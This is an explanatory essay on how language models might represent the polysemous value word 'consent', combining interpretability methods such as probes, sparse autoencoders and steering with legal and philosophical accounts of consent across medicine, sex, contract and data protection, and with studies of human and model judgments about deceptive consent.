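# How language models represent value words with several senses, such as "consent"

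## How a model represents a word in context, and three answers to what a value word corresponds to

The word "consent" appears in both "The nurse recorded the patient's consent to the operation" and "By staying on this site you consent to our use of cookies". In the first sentence it refers to a decision the patient makes after someone has explained the risks, while in the second it refers to staying on the site. "Consent" is a value word, a word that states a moral or legal standard, like "fairness", "harm" and "honesty". People use it in several domains, chiefly medicine, sex, contract and data protection, and the conditions for valid consent differ between them.

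Large language models, which are programs trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next, use the word in all these domains. The companies that build them also write down how the models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document, the Model Spec, as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Suppose such a document contained the rule "respect consent", and someone wanted to check whether anything inside the model corresponds to it. The model might have a single internal quantity that rises whenever consent is at issue. It might have several, such as one for consent to operations and another for consent to cookies. Or it might have no fixed set of quantities, only a procedure that produces a somewhat different internal state for every text.

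Few researchers have studied how language models represent "consent" itself. Most of what is known about such words comes from studies of ordinary words like "bank" and "space", and of words for emotions.

### Several meanings or one broad one

In homonymy, two unrelated meanings share a form, as with the bank of a river and a bank that lends money. In polysemy, the meanings are related, as with the chicken in the yard and the chicken on the plate. Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, cite estimates that about 7% of English words are homonymous and about 84% polysemous. A general word has only one broad sense, which leaves the details open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "uncle", which covers a mother's brother and a father's brother without having two meanings.

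"Consent" is clearly not a homonym, but it is much less clear whether it is polysemous or merely general. Someone could argue that it has one broad sense, roughly a permission that makes acceptable what would otherwise wrong the person, and that each domain only fills in the details. The standard linguistic test is to make one occurrence of the word serve both uses and check whether the sentence sounds odd or comic. "The chicken is chirpy and delicious", an example from Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, sounds wrong because the chicken has to be alive and cooked at once. "She consented to the biopsy and the cookies" also sounds slightly comic, but less so than the chicken example.

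The test is unreliable. Liu points out that "The book is interesting but weighs two kilos" sounds fine, even though "interesting" describes the content and "weighs two kilos" describes the object. Trott and Bergen describe a similar difficulty with "paint": painting a portrait and painting stripes on a parking lot clash in one sentence but not in another. Some linguists conclude that homonymy, polysemy and generality lie on a single scale. If that is right, we shouldn't expect sharp boundaries between them in a language model's internal representations either.

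### From a token to a hidden state

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in a fixed table. The table has one entry for "consent", so at this stage the word gets the same vector in the hospital and website examples. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this starting vector to a context-free definition. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which matches brain recordings to the internal states of the model Llama-3.1-8B, uses the difference between vectors with and without context in its experiments. The model's layer-0 vectors depend only on the word itself, while those at layer 20 of 32 also depend on all the preceding text.

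Between the two lies a stack of layers, each of which adds two updates to the vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention update)ₗ + (feed-forward update)ₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l. This vector is the hidden state of the token at that layer. The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward update transforms only what is already at the current position, a division of labour that *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets out in the same notation of successive additions. So if "water", "mud" and "fish" come shortly before "bank", it is attention that carries their influence to "bank" and moves its state toward the riverside. After "the surgeon explained the risks and the patient gave her", the same mechanism can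 bring the operation into the state at "consent". At the last layer the model converts the state into a probability for every possible next token.

Most current chat models are decoder-only, so the state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The state at "consent" in "consent form" therefore cannot reflect "form". If a sentence begins "Consent to", the state at "Consent" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention an operation or a cookie banner.

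In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) show the problem and a workaround. They built sentences with the same first half and different second halves. In a single pass through the model, the states over the first half are identical by construction. They then gave Mistral-7B each sentence twice and took the states from the second copy, where every token can use the whole first copy. The states over the shared first half now differed, and they were usually closer together for sentences with similar endings than for sentences with dissimilar ones. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) applies the same method to four families of decoder models. *Causal2Vec* (2025) instead adds one token to the input, which a small second model computes from the text in both directions.

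This limit affects how to interpret experiments on ambiguous words. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the state at "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy" with the state at "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Before "bank", the model has processed only "The" in the first sentence and "I need to go to the" in the second. It has not yet reached "river" or "money", so a difference between the two states reflects the different openings, not a settled choice of meaning. Another pair in the paper is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These sentences are the same up to and including "bank", so the two states there must be identical. A study of "consent" therefore has to put the cue before the word or take the state at a later token.

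### Directions, features and the tools that find them

A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states. Projecting a hidden state onto it gives one number, which measures how far the state lies along that direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions, for example one for furriness and another for the Golden Gate Bridge.

The simplest way to find a direction is to average and subtract. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the hidden states over the stories for one emotion, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed the components along which emotionally neutral text varies most, which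 left a direction for that emotion.

Such a direction may track something other than the concept it is named for. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) examines a direction that was supposed to pick out correct answers to questions but instead tracked whether there was an answer at all. With the small model Gemma-2-2B, choosing answers by this direction gave 27.6% correct, compared with 44.4% when the model simply answered. A direction built from texts about consent could likewise track hospitals or forms.

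A model seems to need far more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions. The superposition hypothesis explains how it could represent them all. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, and a model can use a different one for each concept. The concepts then interfere slightly, because a state that lies far along one direction also lies a little way along its neighbours. This interference stays small because any one text involves few of the concepts.

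A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this packing. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's hidden states to approximate each one as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here x is the hidden state, b is a constant vector, d₁ to dₘ are the learned vectors, and the weights f₁(x) to fₘ(x) are never negative. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total size of the weights, so most weights are zero for any given token. Each learned vector, together with its weight on a given text (its activation), is a feature, and the full set of features is a dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the approximation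 accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the hidden states. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of ten million tokens.

A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. It is usually linear, which means it multiplies the state by learned weights, adds a constant and turns the sum into a probability. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trains a separate probe at every layer to predict whether the model will answer "True" or "False". A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

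To test whether a model's output depends on an internal state, researchers have to change that state and watch the output. In steering, they add a direction to the hidden state or hold a feature at an artificially high or low value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an example from the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Asked for the most interesting science, the model normally answered "physics", but it answered "neuroscience" when the researchers forced a feature for the brain sciences to a high value. In activation patching, researchers copy part of the internal state from a run on one text into a run on another. For example, they could copy the state at "consent" from a sentence about surgery into a sentence about cookies. If the model then continues as if the text were about surgery, the output depends on what that state contains.

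Last comes a measure of how far apart two hidden states are. Cosine distance compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine distance is 0 when two states point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Scott and colleagues explain that hidden states often lie in a narrow cone, which makes even unrelated words look similar, and that a few dimensions with very large values can dominate the result. A cosine distance of 0.2 between two uses of "consent" therefore means little without a baseline. For nouns, Scott and colleagues provide a good baseline, which is the distance between "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat", where the word has the same meaning and only its place differs.

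### Word, topic and situation

"The model represents consent" can mean three different things, and conflating them causes much confusion. It can be a claim about the word, meaning the hidden state at the token "consent". It can be about the topic, meaning that the model has features that become active on texts about permission, waivers and consent forms. Or it can be about the situation, meaning that some internal variable tracks whether a person in the text gave valid consent.

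The word "consent", the topic of consent and an act of consent don't always occur together. "They operated without her consent" contains the word and the topic, but she did not consent. In "He told her what the injection would do and asked if she wanted it, and she held out her arm", she consents, but the word does not appear. A lecture on the history of consent law is about the topic but may not describe anyone consenting. The rule "respect consent" is about situations, so a researcher who finds a feature that responds to the word has not yet found the representation needed to apply the rule.

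A word has a large effect on a model's internals, apart from its meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences that share a word but not its meaning (two senses of "bank") with pairs that share a meaning but not the word (two synonyms). For each pair, they measured how much the two sentences activated the same neurons, the individual units of the model's feed-forward parts. Across 407 ordinary nouns and verbs and nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing the word produced more overlap than sharing the meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with a different meaning and 0.076 for a different word with the same meaning. Two uses of "consent" may therefore look alike inside a model just because they share the word. Much of the effect is concentrated in a few dimensions, since removing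 20 of them cut the gap by 37 to 51% in the two models where this was tried.

Topic features are the easiest to see in large dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found one for transit infrastructure that responds to trains, ferries and tunnels, and many of their features work across languages and even for images. Such a feature clearly responds to more than one word, but it can respond both to a situation and to discussion of it. For example, some of their features respond both to computer code with a security flaw and to abstract discussion of security flaws. A similar feature for consent would be active on a story in which someone consents and on an essay about consent, and a reader could not tell from its activation which of the two the model was processing.

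The best evidence that a model can track situations apart from words comes from research on emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog has just died, and the direction for the matching emotion responded. In another test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, and the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. The direction for "terrified" responded more strongly to the dangerous dose, although the user sounds cheerful in both versions. In the later layers, an emotion's direction stayed close to zero when the text said someone was not feeling it, even though the text named the emotion. The directions also affect what the model does. Adding the one for "blissful" at the tokens describing an activity raised the model's preference for that activity by an average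 of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players.

A researcher could apply the same design to consent by writing two versions of a scene that differ in a single fact, such as whether the doctor mentioned the main risk, and looking for a direction that responds to the change. One complication is that consent relates a particular person to a particular act, so a model has to keep track of who agreed to what. In the emotion study, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that holds a character's emotion throughout a text and did not find a convincing one. Instead, the emotion's representation returned when the text referred to that character again. A variable for valid consent might likewise be detectable only at certain tokens, and a researcher who reads the model's state only at the word "consent" could miss it.

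### The three views, stated formally

Let h(w, c, l) be the hidden state of word w in context c at layer l. (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the standard notation, which indexes the state by position and layer; naming the word and the context is handier here.) Fix the word as "consent" and pick one layer. The state then splits into a part that matters for consent and a remainder:

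h(w, c, l) = a(c) · u(c) + r(c)

The number a(c) measures how strongly the context involves consent, the vector u(c) is the direction that represents consent, and r(c) contains everything else, such as grammar, position and which word it is. The three views differ over u(c).

- On the one-variable view, u(c) = u. The direction is the same in every context and only the amount a(c) changes.
- On the family view, u(c) is one of a short fixed list u₁, …, uₖ. A selector s(c) assigns each context to an entry on the list, so that u(c) = uₛ₍c₎. The number k might be four, one for each domain, or somewhat more.
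- On the function view, u(c) depends on the context with no fixed list behind it. Two medical contexts can have different directions, and a context of a new kind gets a new one.

The one-variable view and the family view are special cases of the function view, because a constant is a function, and so is a rule that takes only k different values. The function view alone can't be false, since a transformer computes every hidden state from the context. It becomes a substantive claim only with the addition that no short list of directions would do nearly as well. The dispute is therefore about how much structure u(c) has. In principle, one can measure this by fitting the best k directions to a hundred contexts, then to ten thousand, and checking whether the k needed for a given accuracy levels off. If it levels off at one, the one-variable view is right. If it levels off at a small number above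 one, the family view is right. If k keeps rising as contexts are added, the function view is right.

The first layers can't be used to test these views, because until attention adds information from other words, the state at "consent" is the same in every context and the one-variable view holds trivially. Mixed cases, such as consent to share medical records for research, suggest a selector that blends several directions instead of choosing one. The family view can accommodate a few blends, but if the proportions of the k directions vary freely, the blends form a continuum and the family view differs little from the function view. Steering or patching must also show how to separate a(c) · u(c) from r(c), by identifying which part of the state changes what the model does about consent. Otherwise, a defender of the one-variable view could assign every difference that contradicts it to the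 remainder.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about how people represent words. In the accounts Trott and Bergen describe, the mind either lists each sense separately, stores a core meaning and derives the other senses by rule, or has no separate senses, only positions in a continuous space of meaning. The listed senses resemble the family view, and the continuous space resembles the function view. The core meaning is closest to the one-variable view, though its rules for deriving senses depend on context. Their two experiments with people favoured a hybrid, in which it matters both how far apart two uses are and whether a sense boundary separates them. In the notation above, that would be u(c) = uₛ₍c₎ + δ(c), a short list of senses with a small adjustment for each context. Language models could also work this way. The function view has a precedent in linguistics too. Liu describes words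 like "I" and "today" as encoding a rule of application instead of a fixed set of things they stand for.

The views make different predictions about what an experimenter would see.

| View | Clustering of the states at "consent" | Transfer between domains | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | Once topic is removed, no separate groups; states differ in amount along u | A probe or steering direction from medicine works about as well on cookies | A feature active in all domains survives, perhaps with narrower ones beside it |
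| Family | A few groups with gaps between them, matching the senses | Good within a sense, with a sharp drop from one sense to another | The feature splits into about k features and then stops |
| Function | A continuous spread with no stable number of groups | Declines gradually as contexts grow less alike | Splitting continues, with no natural end |

None of these tests is decisive alone. States can form separate medical and website groups because the texts differ in topic, even if the direction for consent is the same in both. A probe can transfer between contexts just because it has learned to detect the word, or fail to transfer because it has learned to detect mentions of doctors.

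Dictionary size is the weakest of the three. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36% of the active features in several dictionaries responded alike to different senses of the same word, and that a dictionary four times larger had nearly the same share. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether the most active feature changes when a word changes meaning, as when "space" refers to outer space in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in another. Larger dictionaries did better up to a point and then stopped improving. The family view predicts this levelling-off, but it could equally be a limit of the tool.

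The number of features for a word also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. *MetaSAEs* (2026) compares an ordinary sparse autoencoder with one whose training discourages features that other features could replace. The ordinary one had a single feature for "cookies", covering both recipes and browsers. The other had one feature for the food and two overlapping ones for web technology and the tracking of users. Someone who counted the word's senses by counting features would therefore find one in the first dictionary and two or three in the second.

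## The senses of "consent" in medicine, sex, contract and data protection

Knowing how many senses "consent" has in English helps a researcher judge whether a model has too few or too many representations of it. Lawyers and philosophers have written a great deal about what consent requires, but usually about one domain at a time.

### What consent requires in each domain

Medical writers usually break informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness (nobody pressures the patient), competence (she is capable of deciding) and the consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, think there may be more agreement about this list than about anything else in the field, but they deny that it defines informed consent. A doctor who needs an operation may already know all about it, so she can give informed consent without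 disclosure. In their view, the emphasis on disclosure comes from medical convention and malpractice law, where courts need a practical way to decide who is responsible for an injury.

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two senses of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorisation, in which the patient understands what she is doing, is substantially free from control by others, and intentionally authorises a professional to go ahead. A patient who gives in because the doctor ordered it has assented but has not authorised the treatment. The second is effective consent, which is any consent that satisfies the institution's rules, such as a minimum age, a witness or a one-day wait.

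Their example is Carol, a nineteen-year-old who agrees to give a kidney to her twin sister Martie after a car accident. Carol is well informed and has thought about this possibility for years, but in her state people can't consent to surgery until they are twenty-one. She has given informed consent in the autonomous sense but not in the institutional sense. The reverse can happen when a patient signs a form she doesn't understand.

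For sex, the main dispute is over what giving consent consists of. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, describes two camps. Some philosophers hold that consent is a state of mind. They argue that if the point of consent is to protect a person's autonomy, her choice is enough and she doesn't need to express it. Others require communication, partly because a partner can't observe a choice and needs some way to tell whether he has permission. Healey thinks an act of consent has to be observable to both people, and both have to know that it is. He compares it to a traffic light that two drivers can see.

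Canadian courts use both ideas within a single crime. In *R. v. Ewanchuk*, the Supreme Court of Canada divided sexual assault into an act, unwanted sexual touching, and a guilty mind. According to *Consent to Sexual Activity* (2017), a summary of the case law, consent in the first part depends on the complainant's own state of mind at the time, while the second part concerns whether the accused believed that she had communicated consent. For the act, her consent can be absent even if she didn't express a change of mind.

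Contract law puts much more weight on outward agreement. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) opens with *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, a case about a television advertisement that included a fighter jet among the prizes for Pepsi points. The judge dismissed the claim because no reasonable person would have understood the advertisement as an offer. Under the same kind of test, someone who never meant to agree can still be bound, such as a customer who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms. Miller notes in *Consent* that online agreements nobody seriously reads have become the normal way to establish legal consent. He also quotes the contract scholar Brian Bix, who suggests that most modern contracts lack consent in any robust sense and that this hardly affects whether courts enforce them.

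A person who agreed to a contract because of a fraudulent statement can cancel it if relying on that statement was reasonable, as Sommers explains in *Commonsense Consent* (2020). American courts also treat a patient's consent as invalid if the doctor obtained it by lying about side effects. Sex is the exception, as Sommers lists only seven US states where every kind of fraud invalidates sexual consent.

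In data protection, the main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds several conditions. The organisation processing the data must be able to show that the person consented. If it asks for consent inside a longer document, it must set the request apart and use plain language. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Consent is less likely to count as free if a company makes a service conditional on data processing that the service doesn't need. The law firm Bird & Bird advises organisations not to rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power,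 especially if the organisation is a public authority.

The table compares the validity conditions in simplified form, since the details vary between countries.

| Condition | Medicine | Sex | Contract | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The treatment and its risks | No general duty to disclose; the effect of lies varies by place | Reading the terms is usually unnecessary; fraud allows cancellation | The purpose of the processing and the right to withdraw |
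| Capacity | Competence to decide; legal age | Age of consent; no incapacity through drink or drugs | Legal age; ability to understand the transaction | Special rules for children online |
| Freedom from pressure | No controlling influence | No force or threats | No duress | No unnecessary tie to a service; no clear imbalance of power |
| What counts as consenting | An autonomous authorisation, or a procedure that satisfies the rules | A state of mind, a communication, or both | Words or conduct as a reasonable person would understand them | A clear statement or action that the organisation can prove |
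| Effect of a change of mind | Ends permission for treatment still to come | Ends permission at once | Usually none | Ends permission for future processing |

### A change of mind

Suppose that last week Maya agreed to have a knee operation, have sex with her partner this weekend, buy a used car, and let an online shop analyse her purchases. Today, before the operation and the weekend, she changes her mind about all four.

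If Maya withdraws her consent before an operation, the surgeon may not operate. Only her consent would make the operation permissible, and without it the surgeon would commit battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without permission. If she consented and came to regret it only after the operation, her regret wouldn't make the operation unlawful.

Her partner has even less to rely on. Under the Canadian rule, consent has to exist at the time of the sexual activity, so Maya's agreement last week showed only what she expected to want. Her consent can be absent even if she hasn't said she changed her mind, although her partner's guilt would depend partly on what he believed she had communicated.

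Maya can cancel the car purchase if the seller lied about the car in a way that mattered, or if the contract or a consumer law gives her a cooling-off period. Otherwise the seller can hold her to the deal, and she owes the price even though she no longer wants the car. Contracts are useful largely because each side can rely on them after the other changes its mind.

The shop has to stop analysing her purchases, unless it has a legal ground other than consent. But under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't affect the lawfulness of earlier processing. If the shop analysed her purchases on Wednesday, that analysis remains lawful.

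To test a language model with this example, a researcher could write the four stories, end each with "This morning she changed her mind", and compare the model's hidden states before and after that sentence. A variable for whether Maya wants the thing should fall in all four stories. A variable for whether the other side may go ahead should fall in three of them and stay high in the car story. This would help separate consent from topic, because the added sentence is the same in every story and only its consequence differs. It would also separate consent from willingness, which are easy to confuse because they usually occur together.

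### The linguists' tests

The four domains have different rules for consent, but that doesn't by itself show that the word has a different sense in each. The rules for owning a dog differ from the rules for owning a house, for example, but "own" may well mean the same thing for both.

The test with the chirpy and delicious chicken also works for verbs. "Ann ran a marathon and Bob a hotel" sounds like a joke, but "Ann consented to the scan and Bob to the cookies" sounds normal, even with "and Dan to the terms of the sale" added. That suggests "consent" has one broad sense, as "uncle" does.

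The slight comedy of the earlier example, "She consented to the biopsy and the cookies", may have nothing to do with the senses of "consented". "She inherited a castle and a teaspoon" is also comic, although "inherited" means the same for both, because it puts something important next to something trivial. Nor does a normal-sounding sentence prove that a word has only one sense, as the example of the book that weighs two kilos showed.

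Another test is whether someone could affirm and deny the same sentence about the same event without contradiction. "Ann went to the bank, but she didn't go to the bank" can be true if she went to a river bank. Similarly, "Carol gave informed consent, but she didn't give informed consent" can be true if she authorised the operation but was too young for her authorisation to count. This looks like evidence for two senses, both within medicine. A similar split appears in contract, where someone can click "I agree" without agreeing to the terms in any ordinary sense.

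If "consent" is polysemous, its senses may be a state of mind, an outward act and a legal result, all of which occur in medicine, sex, contract and data protection, rather than one sense for each domain. Someone who sorts texts by domain and finds no separate groups of hidden states could therefore conclude that the model has one representation of consent when it actually has several that are shared across the domains.

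A defender of one broad sense could reply to Carol's case that people also say "He's my friend, but he's not really my friend", and this doesn't show that "friend" has two meanings. They may simply mean that he lacks something they expect of friends. Similarly, someone who says "She didn't really consent" could mean that one of the validity conditions is missing.

WordNet, a large electronic dictionary that researchers often use to label word senses, doesn't separate these senses of "consent". It has one sense for the noun, permission to do something, and one for the verb, roughly to give a favourable reply, whereas it has ten for the noun "bank". A test set that takes its labels from WordNet would therefore count consent to surgery and consent to cookies as the same sense. If a model represented them differently, the difference would count as an error or as noise. A good score on such a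 test is little evidence of how a model represents "consent", so anyone studying the word has to write and defend their own labels.

Sommers notes that courts and commentators often use "assent" and "consent" interchangeably, particularly in contract law, while Faden and Beauchamp treat the difference between assent and authorisation as essential. A search for "consent" could therefore miss many relevant contract cases, and a search that includes "assent" would bring in medical cases in which the patient assented but did not authorise anything.

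### Legal and everyday meanings

Hemel (2023), in *Polysemy and the Law*, applies the distinction between polysemy and homonymy to a term's legal and nonlegal meanings. In one of his examples of polysemy, a plurality of the US Supreme Court accepted that a fish is an object and is tangible, but held that it was not a "tangible object" under the statute in question. Another example is "duty". New York's police had no legal duty to protect a subway rider from a stabbing in 2011, although most people would say that the police have a duty to protect the public.

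Hemel thinks such mismatches can be useful. An ordinary word helps the public understand roughly what the law requires and gives judges a starting point for their reasoning, while a somewhat different legal meaning lets courts deal with hard cases. The drawback is that people misunderstand the law, or lose faith in it when they discover the difference.

By this measure "consent" may well be polysemous even if all four domains share one everyday meaning. Language models are trained on court decisions and medical forms as well as novels and online arguments, so their training data contains both legal and everyday uses. A judge and a patient's sister could use the word differently when writing about the same operation. A study that takes all its contract examples from legal documents and all its examples about sex from fiction would confound the difference between legal and everyday use with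 the difference between domains.

### One power or several concepts

Philosophers who favour a single concept start from what consent does. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes permissive consent as releasing people from duties. For example, a patient's consent to an operation releases the surgeon from her normal duty not to cut the patient open. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd, whom Sommers quotes, says that consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift. Healey, too, treats agreeing to an operation, lending someone a car and sharing personal data as uses of the same power.

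On this reading, the validity conditions can vary while the concept stays the same. Dougherty asks in what respects a person must be informed, free and competent, and the answers can differ between an operation and a website because different things are at stake. Healey gives one reason the norms might vary. He argues that among friends and sexual partners, consent gives each person control and also lets them share an understanding that each respects the other's wishes, which is valuable in itself. That reason doesn't apply to ordinary business between strangers, so the rules there can be different.

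Contract poses a difficulty for this reading. When Maya agreed to buy the car, she released the seller from a duty but also took on a duty to pay. Healey calls this binding consent and sets it aside at the start of his article. Sommers writes that consent is "not a homogenous concept" across law. She explains that consent in sex, surgery and police searches concerns a right to keep others away from one's body or property, while contract concerns a right to make arrangements on terms one chooses. Faden and Beauchamp find two "starkly different meanings" within medicine alone.

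It seems more natural to count two concepts of consent here, permissive consent for operations, sex and personal data, and binding consent for contracts. This also explains why Maya's change of mind had so little effect on the car sale. A single concept could cover the car sale if consent were defined more broadly, for instance as any agreement that changes what people owe each other, but that definition would also cover promising to help a friend move house, which hardly anyone would call consent.

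An experiment could therefore plausibly find one broad sense of "consent", two senses that separate permission from commitment, or four or more that follow the domains or the split between attitude, act and legal result. If a researcher found two clusters of hidden states, with contract in one and everything else in the other, that would fit the division between permission and commitment well, but a difference in topic could produce the same clusters. Data protection would help to decide between these explanations, because its texts discuss companies and services, as contract texts do, but the consent in them is a form of permission.

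### How ordinary people judge deception

These distinctions come from experts, but most of the text that language models learn from comes from other people, who may understand "consent" differently. Sommers tested whether they do with short stories in which a person makes clear that some fact would lead them to refuse, the other party lies about that fact, and the person agrees. According to most philosophers and much of the law, such a person has not validly consented.

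Most of her respondents, adults in the United States, disagreed. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank tells her that he is single when he isn't. 100 people rated whether Ellen consented on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 77, and only 12% gave less than 50. They still rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness. Consent ratings were similar for a patient whose doctor lied about insurance cover (67), a man whom the police misled about what they were searching for (82), a research participant whom the investigator misled about the study's purpose (73), and buyers whose seller lied about termites in the house (73).

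Sommers then gave all five stories to a nationally representative sample and found no significant difference between the domains. This is the best evidence that ordinary people use one concept of consent for medicine, sex and contract, but it isn't conclusive. The analysis covered 231 people, each of whom judged one story, so there were fewer than fifty people per story and the study could easily have missed a difference of ten points. All of the stories concerned deception, and none involved personal data. People could still treat the domains differently when someone withdraws consent.

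The respondents mostly judged that a yes given under threat or while drunk was not consent, but their judgments about lies depended on the lie. Another experiment described a woman who has sex with her boyfriend's twin brother, thinking he is her boyfriend. The average rating for consent was 26, compared with 79 when the lie was about being married.

Sommers tested whether the difference arises simply because people care more about who their partner is than about whether he is married. The test used stories in which a lie about the act itself mattered less to the victim than another lie. The 604 respondents still saw less consent when the lie was about the act itself, even though they recognised that the other lie mattered more to the victim. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to help them learn. In one version, the professor lies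 about whether the students will learn anything. In the other, the professor says he will examine Brett's abdomen and then examines his ears. The other stories concerned a tattoo and a purchase, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the three.

Sommers calls a lie "essential" if it is about the act itself and "material" if it is about something else the victim cares about. The distinction is hard to draw because a detailed enough description can make almost any fact part of "the act". In a follow-up paper, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), Sommers looked for a way to identify essential lies without asking about consent. She tried two linguistic tests of how people mentally represent an action, and one of them, the "by" test, predicted their judgments of consent.

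In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021) used stories about sex, medicine and police entry. Participants were less likely to judge consent valid if the person giving it lacked the capacity to make autonomous decisions. Their judgments hardly changed if that person had the capacity but didn't use it. Ordinary people therefore seem to require less for valid consent than Faden and Beauchamp do in their autonomous sense, and to require roughly the same in several domains.

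### Do language models judge consent the same way?

Arbel repeated the purchase story with eight language models current in 2025, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In the essential-lie version, the clerk lies about what the item is, so the customer gets a camera instead of a bicycle, or the reverse. In the material-lie version, the clerk lies about whether the purchase earns points.

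Arbel created 202 fictional people with different ages, incomes, political views and personalities, and randomly assigned each to one version. Every model answered in the role of each person, and also without any role, giving 3,232 judgments in total. Each judgment came from a new session, so a model could not adjust its answer to one version to match the other. The models rated from 1 to 7 whether there was consent and how much the lie mattered to the customer.

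| Average rating (1 to 7) | People, essential lie | People, material lie | Models, essential lie | Models, material lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there consent? | 3.68 | 4.72 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| How much did the lie matter? | 5.46 | 6.31 | 5.00 | 6.41 |

The models' averages are for the sessions with roles. Like people, the models rated the lie about the points as more important but as leaving more consent intact. Seven of the eight models followed the human pattern for consent, and the exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed almost no difference between the two lies. But the models gave much lower consent ratings than people did overall, and the difference between their ratings for the two lies was about a third as large. Arbel suggests that companies may have trained the models to be cautious about consent, but he calls this speculative.

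Arbel concludes that the models have absorbed how ordinary people think about consent, since a model that repeated legal doctrine would have given the opposite answer. That is plausible, but Sommers published the stories and results in 2020, so the models may instead be recalling them from training. Starting a new session for every answer prevents a model from comparing the two versions, but not from recalling a well-known finding. New stories with the same structure would be a better test.

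In another of Arbel's experiments, a customer hears that a service has no fees and later finds a charge of $2.99 in the fine print. All eight models rated the chance that a court would enforce the fee highest, the customer's consent to it lower, and its fairness lowest. People with and without legal training gave the same order in the original study. At least in their answers, then, the models don't treat a binding contract as proof of consent.

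All these results come from models' answers, so they don't show how the models represent consent internally. A model with a single consent variable could give the human pattern if essential lies lowered that variable more than material lies did. A model with a separate feature for commercial consent could also give it, as could one that formed a new representation for each story. Arbel used only the purchase story from Sommers's experiments, so his results don't show whether models judge deception the same way in medicine, sex and contract, as her respondents did.

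## The view that a value word corresponds to one variable

The simplest explanation of the models' answers is that each model has one internal quantity for consent. It rises when someone in the text agrees to something and falls when another person threatens them or lies to them about it, whether the setting is a hospital or a shop. In the earlier notation, the direction u is the same in every context and only the amount a(c) changes. Nobody seems to have argued for this view about "consent", so the case for it has to draw on experiments with other concepts and on a linguistic theory of polysemy.

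### A concept as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis becomes precise once we say what has to stay the same. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a concept as linearly represented if there is one unit vector v such that, whatever values the other concepts take,

f(concept present) − f(concept absent) = αv, with α > 0

Here f gives the model's vector for a text, and the two texts differ only in the concept in question. The number α can vary from pair to pair, but v must be the same for every pair. For example, a researcher could write two versions of a story about surgery, one in which the patient consents and one in which she doesn't, and then do the same with a story about cookies. If the model represents consent linearly, adding consent changes the hidden state in the same direction in both stories. This is the one-variable view,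 with the domain (surgery or cookies) as one of the other concepts.

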